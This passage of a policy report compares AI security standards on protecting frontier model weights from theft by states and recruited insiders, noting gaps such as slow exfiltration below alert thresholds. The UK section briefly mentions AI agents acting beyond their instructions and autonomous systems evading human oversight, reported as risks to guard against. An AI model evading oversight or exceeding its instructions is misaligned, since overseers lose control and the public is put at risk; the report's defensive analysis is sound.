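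The basic controls are again access control and encryption. OWASP adds a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that shields the model from other software on the same machine. OWASP calls this potentially "highly effective".

The entry also covers side channels, in which an attacker works out details of a model from its response times, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. It recommends defences such as adding random delays or noise and shielding the hardware. This is one of the few parts of the guidance that address attacks RAND's experts expected only from states. However, it does not set how effective the defences must be. A small random delay may stop a hobbyist, but an intelligence service could collect measurements for months and average out the noise.

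Two further controls work after the attacker has reached the model. Obfuscation stores the model in a confusing form to make it harder for a thief to understand or extract. The delay probably wouldn't stop a state operation with 100 people and a year to spend. Watermarking puts a hidden mark in a model so that its owner can recognise a copy. This could help in a lawsuit against a competitor who sells the copy, but it would do little against a state that runs the copy in a closed facility, where the owner can't test it.

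### The expected thief

The controls are suited to defending against commercial thieves because those are the thieves OWASP describes. Both entries list the same two consequences of a leak: intellectual property is stolen, for example by a competitor, and the thief can practise attacks on the copy, without rate limits or monitoring, before using them on the real system. OWASP's *2. Input threats* therefore lists protection against model theft among the defences against attacks through inputs.

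Neither entry includes the harm that concerns RAND, in which a state removes a stolen model's safeguards and runs it for its own purposes. According to ISO27001security, ISO/IEC 27090 has a similar limit because it addresses threats that matter to the owner of an AI system rather than to users or third parties. The omission could affect how much a developer spends, as in the earlier example of expected losses.

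The review also says that the ISO standard is mainly about deliberate attacks by "motivated and capable adversaries" and largely disregards threats from insiders. The focus on capable adversaries sounds promising for defence against states, but disregarding insiders would be a serious gap, since such an adversary may get in by recruiting somebody inside the company. The criticism concerns the document as a whole, so individual pages may still address insiders, as the Exchange does when it names insider access as a route to the model.

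In the Exchange, the attacker's strength is only one input to a risk assessment. To estimate the likelihood of an attack, OWASP suggests considering the attacker's capabilities, tools, budget and motive, the number of potential attackers and their risk of getting caught. RAND fixes these factors for each class of attacker, while the Exchange leaves the estimate to the company. The company can then mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk.

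### prEN 18282, the European draft

A European standard on the same subject could have legal effects that guidance lacks. The European Commission asked CEN and its sister body CENELEC for standards to support the EU's AI Act, and prEN 18282 is the one on cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC sent the draft out for comment in May 2026, and publication is forecast for 12 January 2027. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, a product that conforms to it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

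In some respects the draft is more precise than the ISO material. It defines model weights as numerical values that a model acquires in training and that influence its output. Its annex on AI-specific assets is normative, meaning it is part of the requirements. The draft also has clauses on testing, including confidentiality tests and red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers.

ISO/IEC 27090's treatment of theft is nevertheless confusing. Its definition of model theft includes direct access, and a note classes model theft as a "confidentiality attack". But the notes on confidentiality attacks describe them as exploiting a system's outputs, responses or interfaces. Someone who logs in to a storage server and copies the file containing the weights doesn't need to use the model's outputs. A developer could therefore read the measures against confidentiality attacks as applying only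 to extraction.

The draft's stated aim is resilience against unauthorised third parties who try "to alter the use, outputs or performance" of a system. Copying the weights alters none of these, and an employee with a valid account may not count as a third party. The draft excludes conventional security of the underlying infrastructure, although an advisory annex recommends including AI in the company's security management system.

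The draft also applies mainly to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Leon Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter from the systems that other companies build on them. A frontier developer could follow prEN 18282 voluntarily, but the standard does not focus on the weights of general-purpose models.

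### Three tracks without a common map

Developers in Europe now face three overlapping documents on AI security: ISO/IEC 27090, prEN 18282 and ETSI's baseline standard, EN 304 223. The three draw on common earlier documents and share some definitions, but no published table seems to match their provisions one by one.

The European draft has an annex on its relationship to the AI Act, but its annex on other related standards is only one page long. OWASP lists mapping the Exchange to ETSI's work and other frameworks among its 2026 projects, which suggests that the mapping was unfinished when it wrote the list. Nannini and colleagues found a similar shortage of official guidance for AI agents, so providers had to rely on the Act, the draft standards and their own judgement.

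This leads to some duplicated paperwork, since a company cannot simply show that work done for one document satisfies another. Gaps in coverage matter more for weight security. "Model theft" can mean extracting a model through queries in one clause and copying its files in another, and both the Exchange and prEN 18282 leave conventional security to other standards. A mapping that listed "copying the weight files from storage" as a separate line would show which document, if any, requires a defence against it. The mapping would add no requirements, so it would not make that defence strong enough to stop a state.

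### The five questions

ISO/IEC 27090 identifies weights as an asset more clearly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. ISO's abstract includes AI models among the things to protect, the definition in the draft covers direct copying, and the Exchange and prEN 18282 both mention weights explicitly. The main weakness is the use of one term for both theft and extraction.

None of this material specifies an attacker that the defence must stop. The Exchange advises companies to consider an attacker's abilities and budget, but a developer can still decide that the strongest attacker it faces is a competitor. The European draft has a subclause on what testers should assume an attacker knows, but knowledge of a model is different from the money and staff of an intelligence service.

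The recommendations are also not graded by level. OWASP publishes a separate checklist for AI applications, AISVS, with three levels of verification, so people in this field are evidently willing to grade requirements. However, OWASP describes those levels as aligned with its older standard for applications, not with classes of attacker.

Some measures are specific to weight theft, above all segregation, confidential computing and protection against side channels, but they are brief recommendations. The European draft includes testing by attack for AI-specific threats, and the Exchange has a section on tools for attacking models. Such tests mostly show whether a model can be fooled or made to reveal something, while the developer in the test case needs someone to try to steal the weight file.

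If that developer applied all of the Exchange's advice, the recruited employee might well fail to copy the weights. Segregation could remove the employee's access, and confidential computing could hide the weights even from engineers who kept theirs. But if the developer read ISO/IEC 27090 and only limited its customers' queries, leaving its servers unchanged, no auditor would object and the employee could still copy the file.

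## The UK Code of Practice and the ETSI baseline standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, but unlike ISO/IEC 27090 it contains requirements, one of which concerns model weights. The Code became the basis of a European standard, EN 304 223, which is free to download.

### From a British code to a European standard

The Code builds on guidelines that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, published in November 2023 with the endorsement of 19 international partners. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted on a draft code from 15 May to 9 August 2024. It received 123 responses, most from organisations, according to its *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*. Eighty percent of respondents supported the plan to write a voluntary code and then develop it into a global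 standard. The draft had 12 principles, each supported by 83 to 90 percent of respondents, and the final Code has 13.

The government published the Code on 31 January 2025. DSIT (2025) announced that it would submit the text to ETSI's committee on securing AI and later update the Code to match the resulting standard. ETSI published its first version in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. To become a European standard, the text also needed approval from national standards organisations, which reviewed it and voted in favour, as IoT Insider reported. That procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and on the last day ETSI adopted the standard as EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

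National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Adoption gives the standard wide recognition but does not make it law. The catalogue entry for Estonia's edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not link it to any EU directive or regulation. Conforming to EN 304 223 therefore doesn't seem to bring the presumption of compliance with the AI Act that prEN 18282 is meant to provide.

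The wording hardly changed between the Code and the European standard. ETSI replaced "may" with "can", added definitions of machine-learning terms and explained how the roles in the text relate to those in the AI Act. It dropped a table showing which kinds of British organisation fall within the Code's scope. The requirement on weights is the same in both. ETSI also added a small but unhelpful cross-reference to the provision on protecting sensitive data. It refers readers to clause 5.2.3 for details, but that clause is about supply chains and contains nothing on who may open a file.

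### Principles, verbs and roles

The standard groups its 13 principles by phase of an AI system's life and divides them into 72 numbered provisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* also reported 72 provisions in the April specification, so ETSI probably didn't add or remove any.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Provisions with a "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
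| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 26 | 18 |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 31 | 22 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | 5 | 4 |
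| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 8 | 3 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 2 |

In the provisions, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and the other 23 contain only recommendations. Even a "shall" binds only a company that has chosen to follow the text, since the Code defines the word as "a requirement for the voluntary Code". But a company that claims to conform cannot skip a "shall" just because its own risk assessment found no need for it. Under ISO/IEC 42001, it could skip an Annex A control for that reason.

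Most duties fall on three roles: Developers, who create or adapt a model; System Operators, who deploy a model in their infrastructure; and Data Custodians, who control data permissions and data integrity. One company can hold several roles. For example, a frontier developer that trains a model and runs it for customers is both a Developer and a System Operator. Two other groups, End-users and Affected Entities, mainly receive information and support.

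The standard's exemption for research systems could cause disputes. It is "not designed for academics" who build systems only for research, which it describes in brackets as systems that will not be deployed. A frontier developer would be stretching this exemption by applying it to an unreleased model, because a company is not an academic. But unreleased models may be the most valuable ones a developer has, and a requirement that explicitly covered them would have settled the matter.

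### "Proportionate protections"

The word "weights" occurs in only one provision, 5.2.1-4.2, which requires Developers to take "proportionate" measures to protect weights or training data that might be confidential. This condition excludes developers who publish their weights for anyone to download. Because the weights only have to be potentially confidential, a frontier developer that keeps its weights private cannot reasonably argue that the provision doesn't apply.

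This requirement is firmer than anything in the two ISO standards. ISO/IEC 42001 covers models only in its guidance, and a developer can disregard ISO/IEC 27090. Under this requirement, an assessor can ask to see the protections and object if there are none.

The standard does not specify what the protections must be proportionate to, which makes it difficult to decide how much protection is enough. The measure could be the cost of training the model, the harm that a thief could do with it, the strength of the likely thief or the developer's budget. Proportionate protection might mean RAND's SL4 or SL5 if it is measured against the harm from theft by a state, or encryption and a short list of authorised staff if it is measured against what other software companies do for their source code.

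Suppose an assessor tells the developer in the test case that its protections are too weak to stop an intelligence service. The developer can reply that nobody has confirmed a theft of frontier weights and that isolating its servers would delay research. It can also cite a provision in principle 3, under which System Operators choose controls in view of "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". The assessor may have the better argument, but the standard has no threshold that would settle the disagreement.

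### Other provisions that apply to weights

Several provisions cover weights without mentioning them, because they apply to assets, components or things that staff can access, and these include models. The table applies these provisions to the test-case developer, which has two data centres and 200 employees with access. "Ordinary security" here means what a well-run software company would have for its code and customer data.

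| Provision | Requirement | What the developer would do | Does ordinary security already satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory (5.2.1-1) | Keep "a comprehensive inventory" of assets and their connections | List the model and the systems in both data centres | Mostly, once the company adds the model to its existing list |
| Tracking (5.2.1-2) | Have processes and tools to track, authenticate and secure assets | Record each version of the model and who changed it | Mostly; software teams do this for code |
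| Sensitive data (5.2.1-4) | Protect it against "unauthorized access" | Set permissions on the files, if it counts weights as data | Yes |
| Access control (5.2.2-1) | Evaluate access controls and "identify appropriate measures" for models and pipelines | Review why 200 people have access | Yes, if regular access reviews include the model |
| Separate environments (5.2.2-3) | Create dedicated environments for development, with "separation and principle of least privilege" | Separate the training cluster and remove unnecessary access | Only partly |
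| Suppliers (5.2.3-1 and 5.1.2-7) | Follow secure supply chain processes and check external providers | Examine its software suppliers and any company that hosts its servers | Mostly |
| Hashes (5.2.4-1.2) | Release "cryptographic hashes" for model components given to others | Nothing, if it gives out no components | Often; software publishers commonly do this |
| Logging (5.4.2-1) | "Log system and user actions" | Keep logs of the live service | Yes |
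| Disposal (5.5.1-2) | "Securely delete applicable data and configuration details" of a retired model | Wipe old copies in both data centres | Partly; the company first has to know where the copies are |

The requirement for separate environments with least privilege would help this developer most, because it gives people only the access their work requires. Suppose 60 of the 200 employees need the weights. If each has a one percent chance of giving in to a recruiter, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one does falls from about 87 percent to about 45 percent. But a state chooses its recruits for their access, so it would approach one of the 60. The standard doesn't limit how many people can have access or require a second person to approve a copy of the weights.

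The stated reason for the separation is also about data. Training data that isn't public "shall only be present" in the training and development environments. No similar rule limits where the weights can be kept, and they also have to be in the live service for customers to use the model. A developer would have to work out for itself which other systems may hold a copy.

The inventory is less useful than it sounds because the standard does not define "asset". An assessor might accept one entry per model, even if a researcher has left a copy on a forgotten server. A stricter assessor could insist that "comprehensive" means every copy. The difference matters for weight theft because a thief will look for an unguarded copy.

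A company can satisfy the provision on sensitive data with permissions that keep unauthorised people from opening the file. Those permissions would not stop the recruited employee, who is authorised to open the file but not to take it away. To stop the recruit, the company would need to control what authorised people can do with the file, for instance by letting them run the model through an interface that never gives them the weights. The standard does not require such an interface.

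Logs could expose the recruit, but only System Operators are required to keep them. The developer is a System Operator for its live service, but its training cluster arguably falls under its role as a Developer. Developers do have to keep an audit trail covering the operation and life cycle of their models, which might include moves of the file between systems. Analysing the logs for anomalies and security breaches is only a recommendation for System Operators, so the developer could have a complete record of the theft that nobody had read.

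Hashes are file fingerprints and, like the integrity checks that OWASP recommends, they reveal tampering but not copying. The provision also covers only components that a developer makes available to others, not weights it keeps private.

The supply chain provisions also focus mainly on what comes into the company. They require care with components that might be badly made, poorly documented or malicious. This is relevant to theft because a compromised component could send the weights out. A developer that uses an outside provider, such as a data centre company, must also carry out due diligence and "should" ensure that the provider follows the standard too. The standard likewise only recommends that contracts with cloud companies support compliance.

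Only two provisions cover disposal, but they deserve attention because an old model can still be dangerous if misused. When a company retires a model, it has to delete "applicable data and configuration details". This loose wording doesn't mention weights, but they presumably count as applicable data because the principle's title includes "model disposal". A developer might still keep an archived copy for research, and that copy would need the same protection as before the model was retired.

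The standard is more concrete about attacks through a model's interface. One provision requires developers that offer an API, which lets customers' programs use the model, to apply controls against attacks, and suggests limiting how often someone can query the model. Another recommends checking whether users could reverse engineer non-public aspects of the model from its outputs. Both provisions are useful against extraction. The one provision on weight files gives no example of a protective measure. None of the 72 provisions requires background checks on staff, a cap on outgoing data or a ban on portable drives near the servers.

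### The threats a company has to consider

Principle 3 requires Developers and System Operators to "analyse threats and manage security risks". It recommends threat modelling, in which a company works out how someone might attack a system. The company should update this analysis regularly and cover attacks specific to AI. The examples given are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, and do not include theft of the model.

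A thorough analysis would still include theft, since the general requirement covers all threats and the examples are not a complete list. But none of the 72 provisions mentions states, criminal groups or malicious insiders, and the word "attacker" appears only once, in the provision on APIs. A developer can therefore analyse how its model might leak without considering who would want it or how much they would spend.

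Under principle 2, Developers and System Operators have to ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". This seems to require a result, which would be unusual in a general standard, but it doesn't apply to a state that copies the weights from a storage server. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, and copying the weights from storage doesn't involve sending the model any inputs.

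EN 304 223 also has no levels. The same 72 provisions apply to a frontier developer and to a person who adapts a small model at home, since "Developers" includes individuals. A company can scale its measures up or down through the risk assessment and the word "proportionate". That flexibility lets everyone use the same text, but it means an outsider cannot tell from a company's claim of conformity which attackers the company could stop.

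ETSI's reference list shows where the drafters looked for threats. It includes OWASP's AI Exchange, which also contributed to ISO/IEC 27090, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It omits RAND's 2024 report, the most detailed public account of state theft, though this doesn't prove that the drafters overlooked the threat.

### The organisations it was written for

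The government justified the Code on the grounds that AI differs from other software, citing data poisoning, model obfuscation, indirect prompt injection and differences in data management. It also wanted organisations in the AI supply chain to know which baseline requirements to implement. Those aims suit the many businesses that were adding AI to their products with little experience of securing it.

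The examples suggest the same audience. The Code's table of typical cases mostly lists software vendors that build AI or buy it from others, and organisations that create AI for their own use. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a small organisation whose language model helps with contract negotiations, legal research, and advice on crops and pests. ETSI also promised a practical guide for small and medium-sized enterprises, with case studies from various settings.

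The consultation figures are good evidence that organisations found the plan acceptable, but much weaker evidence that it would adequately protect frontier weights. Many respondents would have had to follow the Code themselves, and the high support for each principle shows that they considered it reasonable for a company like theirs. A requirement for hardware limits on outgoing data would have made no sense to most of them, and a proposal designed to stop foreign intelligence services would probably have received far less support.

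A baseline is a sensible response to the problem the government described. If thousands of companies keep an inventory, separate their development systems and delete old models, attackers will find fewer easy targets. Some of these companies supply frontier developers, and a state might otherwise use them to break into those developers' systems. The standard falls short only if someone treats it as evidence of protection it was not designed to provide.

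### The implementation guide and the conformance specification

ETSI published its *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128) in May 2025, after the technical specification. The UK government had written an implementation guide because consultation respondents asked for help, and it planned to submit that guide to ETSI with the Code. ETSI's 74-page version goes through the provisions one by one, with scenarios and examples of practical solutions.

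The guide has little room to explain what "proportionate" means for weights. Its entry on weights and confidential training data starts on page 42, as does the next principle, so the entry takes up less than a page. This is typical of the guide, which covers all 72 provisions in 54 pages, or about three quarters of a page each. RAND, by contrast, wrote a long report on weight security alone.

The guide cannot add requirements. ETSI classes it as a technical report, in which "should" is the strongest verb, and EN 304 223 lists it among references that a company doesn't need to follow to conform. A developer could ignore an excellent example in the guide and choose a weaker measure if it could defend that measure as proportionate.

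ETSI describes another companion document, TS 104 216, as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the standard's provisions. ETSI was still developing it when techUK, a British technology trade association, reported on the new standard in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI's baseline for consumer devices, EN 303 645, also has its own test specification, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* describes.

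A conformance specification could make assessments more consistent. For example, it might require every assessor to ask for a list of the people who can read the weights, or to check that someone has tested the separation between development and production. However, an assessor can only test against what the standard requires. If the developer's own risk assessment determines what protection is proportionate, two assessors may agree that a company meets the standard even though a state could defeat its protections.

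In *A review of the UK government AI security guidance*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that an organisation can comply fully with a standard and still have poor security. It adds that compliance can make security worse if it becomes an aim in itself, especially when both are funded from the same budget. For a frontier developer, documenting compliance with all 72 provisions could take money away from the few measures that would stop a well-funded thief. The firm bases its warning on professional experience rather than measured evidence, and a company with no security programme would probably still benefit from following the provisions.

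### The UK measures of October 2026

On 12 October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the UK minister for AI, announced further AI security measures in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). The government would urgently extend a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems. Two pilots had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments. The government would also plan its response to incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm, and explore how British hardware expertise could help verify developers' claims about their systems. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was already evaluating new ones, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

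These measures mostly concern what AI might do to Britain, through cyberattacks or by acting beyond its instructions, and set no requirements for guarding a developer's weights. Narayan's statement does not mention the Code of Practice. Verification could become relevant to weights, since outsiders cannot easily check a developer's claim that its servers are secure, but the government has only promised to explore it.

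The statement also raised the possibility of strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would expand the UK's security rules for essential services. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government wanted to protect services such as hospitals and utilities against AI risks, including autonomous systems that evade human oversight. The government would also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses.

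The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry to follow. That summary does not mention the Code either. The secondary legislation could still refer to the Code or to EN 304 223, which would give the voluntary text some legal force.

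The reach of the new powers is contentious. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and sanction those that refused. The Bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith objected that Parliament had little time to examine the clause and that Britain depends on access to foreign models. If Smith's reading is right, the government could make demands of frontier developers, but the amendment itself sets no level of protection for their weights.

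Other parts of the Bill might apply to a theft. It would treat data centres above certain thresholds as essential services, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) describes a duty to notify the authorities within 24 hours of becoming aware of a qualifying incident and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. The duty would extend to significant incidents that affect the security of systems without immediately disrupting a service, which is important for weights because copying a file disrupts nothing. Reporting would still happen only after somebody noticed the theft.

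The Bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, groups other gaps in British AI law under ten headings. These include mandatory incident reporting, independent verification of safety claims, and controls on training and internal use. One heading covers "irreversible release", where a developer publishes weights and cannot recall them. None specifically covers theft, although developers cannot recall stolen weights either.

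### The five questions

EN 304 223 does better than the ISO standards on the first question, whether weights are an asset to protect. One of its requirements mentions weights and includes a duty to protect them if they could be confidential. The standard doesn't define weights or require a list of every copy, but a developer that left its weights unprotected would clearly fail to conform.

The standard does not specify what kind of attacker a company should defend against. Each company analyses its own threats, and the standard's suggested attacks do not include model theft. The requirements also have no graded levels, so a customer or government cannot use the standard to rate whether a "proportionate" measure is strong or weak.

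Few of the measures are specific to weight theft. The developer in the test case would have to introduce separate environments and least privilege, which would make the weight files harder to reach. It wouldn't have to limit the flow of data out of its data centres or involve a second person when someone opens the weights, but a strict assessor could argue that proportionate protection for such valuable files includes those two measures.

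The standard requires developers to carry out a security assessment that includes testing the models and systems they release. It recommends, with the word "should", that they use independent testers with skills relevant to AI. It does not require those testers to attempt a theft, and a model that stays on the research cluster doesn't need a test under this provision. An outside team posing as an employee with access would soon find out whether such an employee could leave with the weights, but the developer would have to commission that exercise on its own initiative.

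## The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix

EN 304 223 leaves each company to work out what "proportionate" protection for its weights means. The AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls for AI systems that run in the cloud, is more detailed. It comes with instructions for auditors on what evidence to look for, sometimes including evidence about weights.

*Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) announced the first version in July 2025. The current version, 1.1, dates from June 2026 and has 247 controls in 18 domains, four more controls than the previous version. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) credits the text to the Alliance's Security Controls Catalog Working Group and its wider research community.

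Seventeen of the domains come from the Cloud Controls Matrix, the Alliance's older catalogue for ordinary cloud services, and cover subjects such as encryption, personnel and data centres. The eighteenth, Model Security, is new and has 13 controls. Having conventional and model-specific controls in one catalogue is useful against weight theft, because OWASP's AI Exchange and the European draft leave conventional break-ins to other documents. AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, does the same. The Alliance found no counterpart in AIUC-1 for 104 of the Matrix's controls, and 97 of those concern conventional matters such as physical security and staff.

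The Alliance's comparison with ISO/IEC 42001 is harder to accept. Bregkou reports that ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the 247 controls and entirely lacks only five. But ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls on background checks or surveillance cameras. The Alliance presumably counted a general clause as coverage if a company could use it to justify a specific measure. So an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that its holder has implemented those 145 controls.

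### How a control is laid out

For example, the specification for control DCS-05 requires a company to have approved policies for transporting physical storage media securely and to review those policies at least once a year, but it does not mention AI. Separate guidelines explain how each kind of company should implement the control and how an auditor should assess it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) says an auditor should verify that a developer encrypts any drives containing training data or weights and ships them in tamper-evident packaging. The auditor should also examine the log of who held the drives.

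A spreadsheet sorts the controls by five attributes:

- Type: whether the control is specific to AI, common to AI and cloud services, or specific to the cloud, as the security software company Tripwire explains.
- Ownership: which company has to carry out the control.
- Relevance: which parts of the system's architecture it applies to.
- Life cycle: the phases it applies to, from preparation to retirement.
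- Threat: which of nine categories it addresses. ReversingLabs, another security vendor, lists model theft among them, alongside model manipulation, data poisoning and disclosure of sensitive data.

The model-theft tag helps a developer find relevant controls, but it doesn't show whether a control hinders copying files or only extraction through queries, or how capable a thief the control would stop. The specifications and guidelines give more information on both points.

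### Where weights appear

The table counts the controls in four domains whose text mentions weights.

| Domain | Controls | Specifications that mention weights | Auditing guidelines for developers that mention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model security | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Encryption and key management | 21 | 0 | 16 |
| Personnel | 15 | 0 | 3 |
| Data centres | 18 | 0 | 3 |

Bregkou lists "model weights protection" among the subjects of the model-security domain, but that domain's guidelines mention weights least often. They do so only once, under a control on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the protection for secret weights comes from the domains that the Alliance originally wrote for cloud services.

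Weights appear only in the guidelines, not in the specification that a company has to meet. Auditors following the guidelines are expected to use professional judgement and adapt their procedures, so one auditor might insist on seeing how a developer encrypts its weights, while another might accept an encryption policy that mainly covers customer data.

### The model-security domain

| Controls | What the developer does | Effect on theft of the weight files |
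|---|---|---|
| MDS-01, training pipeline | Secures the data, code and infrastructure used in training | Could prevent theft, depending on the measures chosen |
| MDS-02, scanning | Scans model files for vulnerabilities and attacks at each hand-over | Small; might catch a malicious file that lets an intruder in |
| MDS-03 to MDS-05, documentation | Describes the model's uses and limits and keeps the description accurate | None |
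| MDS-06 and MDS-07, adversarial attacks | Analyses attacks on each model and hardens the model against them | Mainly helps against extraction through queries |
| MDS-08, integrity | Compares file fingerprints at least once a year and after any change of hands | None, since copying does not alter the file |
| MDS-09, signing | Signs models and verifies the signature when loading or transferring them | None, since a thief can skip the verification |
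| MDS-10 and MDS-11, reliability | Monitors performance and prepares for failures | None, and spare copies give a thief more targets |
| MDS-12, open models | Assesses the risks of open models | None for secret weights |
| MDS-13, file formats | Stores models in secure formats | Small, for the same reason as scanning |

MDS-01 is the most useful of these against theft. Under the guidelines, the auditor should review code, assess the security of the training infrastructure and interview staff. A separate control on independent assessments adds that the auditor should confirm that the audit covers the training environments. This scope check is an improvement on ISO/IEC 42001, under which a certified developer could leave its research cluster out of scope.

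MDS-01 does not specify how secure the training pipeline has to be. The guidelines' example of best practice is the OWASP Top 10, a list of common web application weaknesses. A cluster with none of those weaknesses could still let an authorised employee copy the weights.

The reliability controls can work against secrecy. The guidelines for MDS-11 favour redundancy, and those for a data-centre control tell the auditor to confirm that the developer keeps backups of critical model files in separate locations. Backups are sensible protection against fire or hardware failure, but each one is another complete copy that a thief could steal, and neither control limits how many copies a developer can keep.

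The guidelines also need editing in places. For example, the MDS-13 guidelines for auditing developers describe the duties of a different kind of company, so auditors have to guess which checks apply.

### Encryption and key management

The Matrix is most specific about weights in CEK-03, which requires data to be encrypted in storage, in transit and, "where applicable", in use. An auditor should verify that the developer encrypts its stored weights with an approved algorithm and manages the keys in a central system.

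The guidelines for CEK-02 call for separating the duties of the people who develop models, run the infrastructure and manage the keys. A storage administrator could then copy the encrypted file but not read it without help from someone with access to the key. This separation comes close to RAND's requirement that more than one person approve sensitive access, although it wouldn't stop an employee whose own account can decrypt the file.

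Encryption key records could help an investigation. The guidelines recommend tracking the keys for weights separately from general infrastructure keys and raising an alert when someone uses a key suspiciously. An unusual decryption of the weights might then stand out, but a theft would be harder to spot if the thief's job involved decrypting them every day.

Twelve of the 21 controls cover stages in a key's life, such as generation, rotation, revocation and destruction, or the records about it. They are good practice, but they mostly help before a theft, because changing or destroying keys does not affect a decrypted copy of the weights that a thief already has.

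The larger gap is in protecting weights while a model is running, which is the purpose of the confidential computing in RAND's SL4. CEK-03 mentions encrypting data in use, but none of its 12 checks for auditing developers covers weights in memory. A developer could argue that such encryption is not "applicable" because it slows the model down.

### Access, personnel and data centres

The access controls require least privilege, access on a "need to know" basis, and a review of everyone's access at least once a year. Privileged users must use multifactor authentication, such as a password and a physical key, and their rights must expire after a limited time. In the test case, these controls should shorten the list of 200 employees, as the least-privilege requirement in EN 304 223 would.

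Time limits on access protect against theft less than they seem to. Copying the test-case model takes a little over two hours, so an employee with access for a single eight-hour shift could copy it three times.

Some of the checks cover who can change a model rather than who can read its files. For one change-management control, the auditor obtains a complete list of the people and systems able to modify each sampled model. Another check, on "need to know", covers who can contribute to the repositories that hold the weights. Stealing weights only requires read access, so an auditor could accurately list everyone able to alter a model and still miss some of the people able to copy it.

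The personnel controls start with background checks, which should be proportionate to the sensitivity of the data and the company's acceptable risk. The guidelines suggest checking, for example, criminal records, employment history and education. But the specification applies to new employees, so a company can comply without ever rechecking an employee whom a state recruits five years after they were hired.

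A more promising control, HRS-02, covers acceptable use of the company's technology. The auditor should verify that the policy explicitly prohibits staff from exfiltrating weights, and that the company has measures to detect violations, such as alerts for suspicious uploads and downloads. The rule would not deter a spy, but the alerts might catch one, depending on how the company sets them. A recruit who took 10 gigabytes a day would have the whole terabyte in 100 days, perhaps without triggering an alert designed for large transfers.

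The data-centre controls require fences or other barriers, surveillance, and a record of who enters secure areas. Anyone moving hardware, software or data off site needs written or cryptographically verifiable authorisation, and the guidelines apply this to model files. A dishonest employee could ignore this rule, so stopping one takes a physical or technical barrier. RAND bans portable drives near the servers at SL4, but none of the 18 controls does.

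### Weights on another company's cloud

The Matrix's main advantage over the other general standards is its treatment of shared responsibility. It distinguishes five roles:

- A cloud service provider supplies the infrastructure on which AI systems run.
- A model provider develops, trains and distributes models.
- An orchestrated service provider offers a platform through which businesses use and manage models.
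- An application provider builds products for end users.
- An AI customer uses the resulting services.

If the second data centre in the test case belongs to a cloud company, the developer might assume that the cloud company protects everything on its servers, while the cloud company assumes that customers protect their own files. The Matrix assigns each control to an owner, which makes it harder for both to overlook the same task. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026), the cloud company has to implement controls for the services it provides. The developer remains responsible for its model and also has to check the cloud company. Under about half of the data-centre guidelines for developers, the auditor examines how the developer oversees outside facilities, for example whether it confirmed that the cloud company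 has adequate surveillance.

Two of the controls give the developer some power over its cloud provider. CEK-08 requires service providers to let customers manage their own encryption keys. If the developer holds the keys, a cloud employee who copies its stored files gets only encrypted data. IAM-11 lets customers take part, where applicable, in approving agreed high-risk access roles. The developer could use this to ask for a say in which cloud administrators have privileged access to the machines running its model.

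These protections are still incomplete against a state attacker. The developer often checks its host by reading certificates and audit reports, which may not show what kind of attacker the data centre could withstand. Customer-held keys protect stored files but not weights in memory, so protecting the weights from a cloud administrator recruited by a state requires confidential computing or a very trustworthy host. The Matrix would make it clearer who was responsible for a failure, but that would not recover stolen weights.

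### STAR for AI

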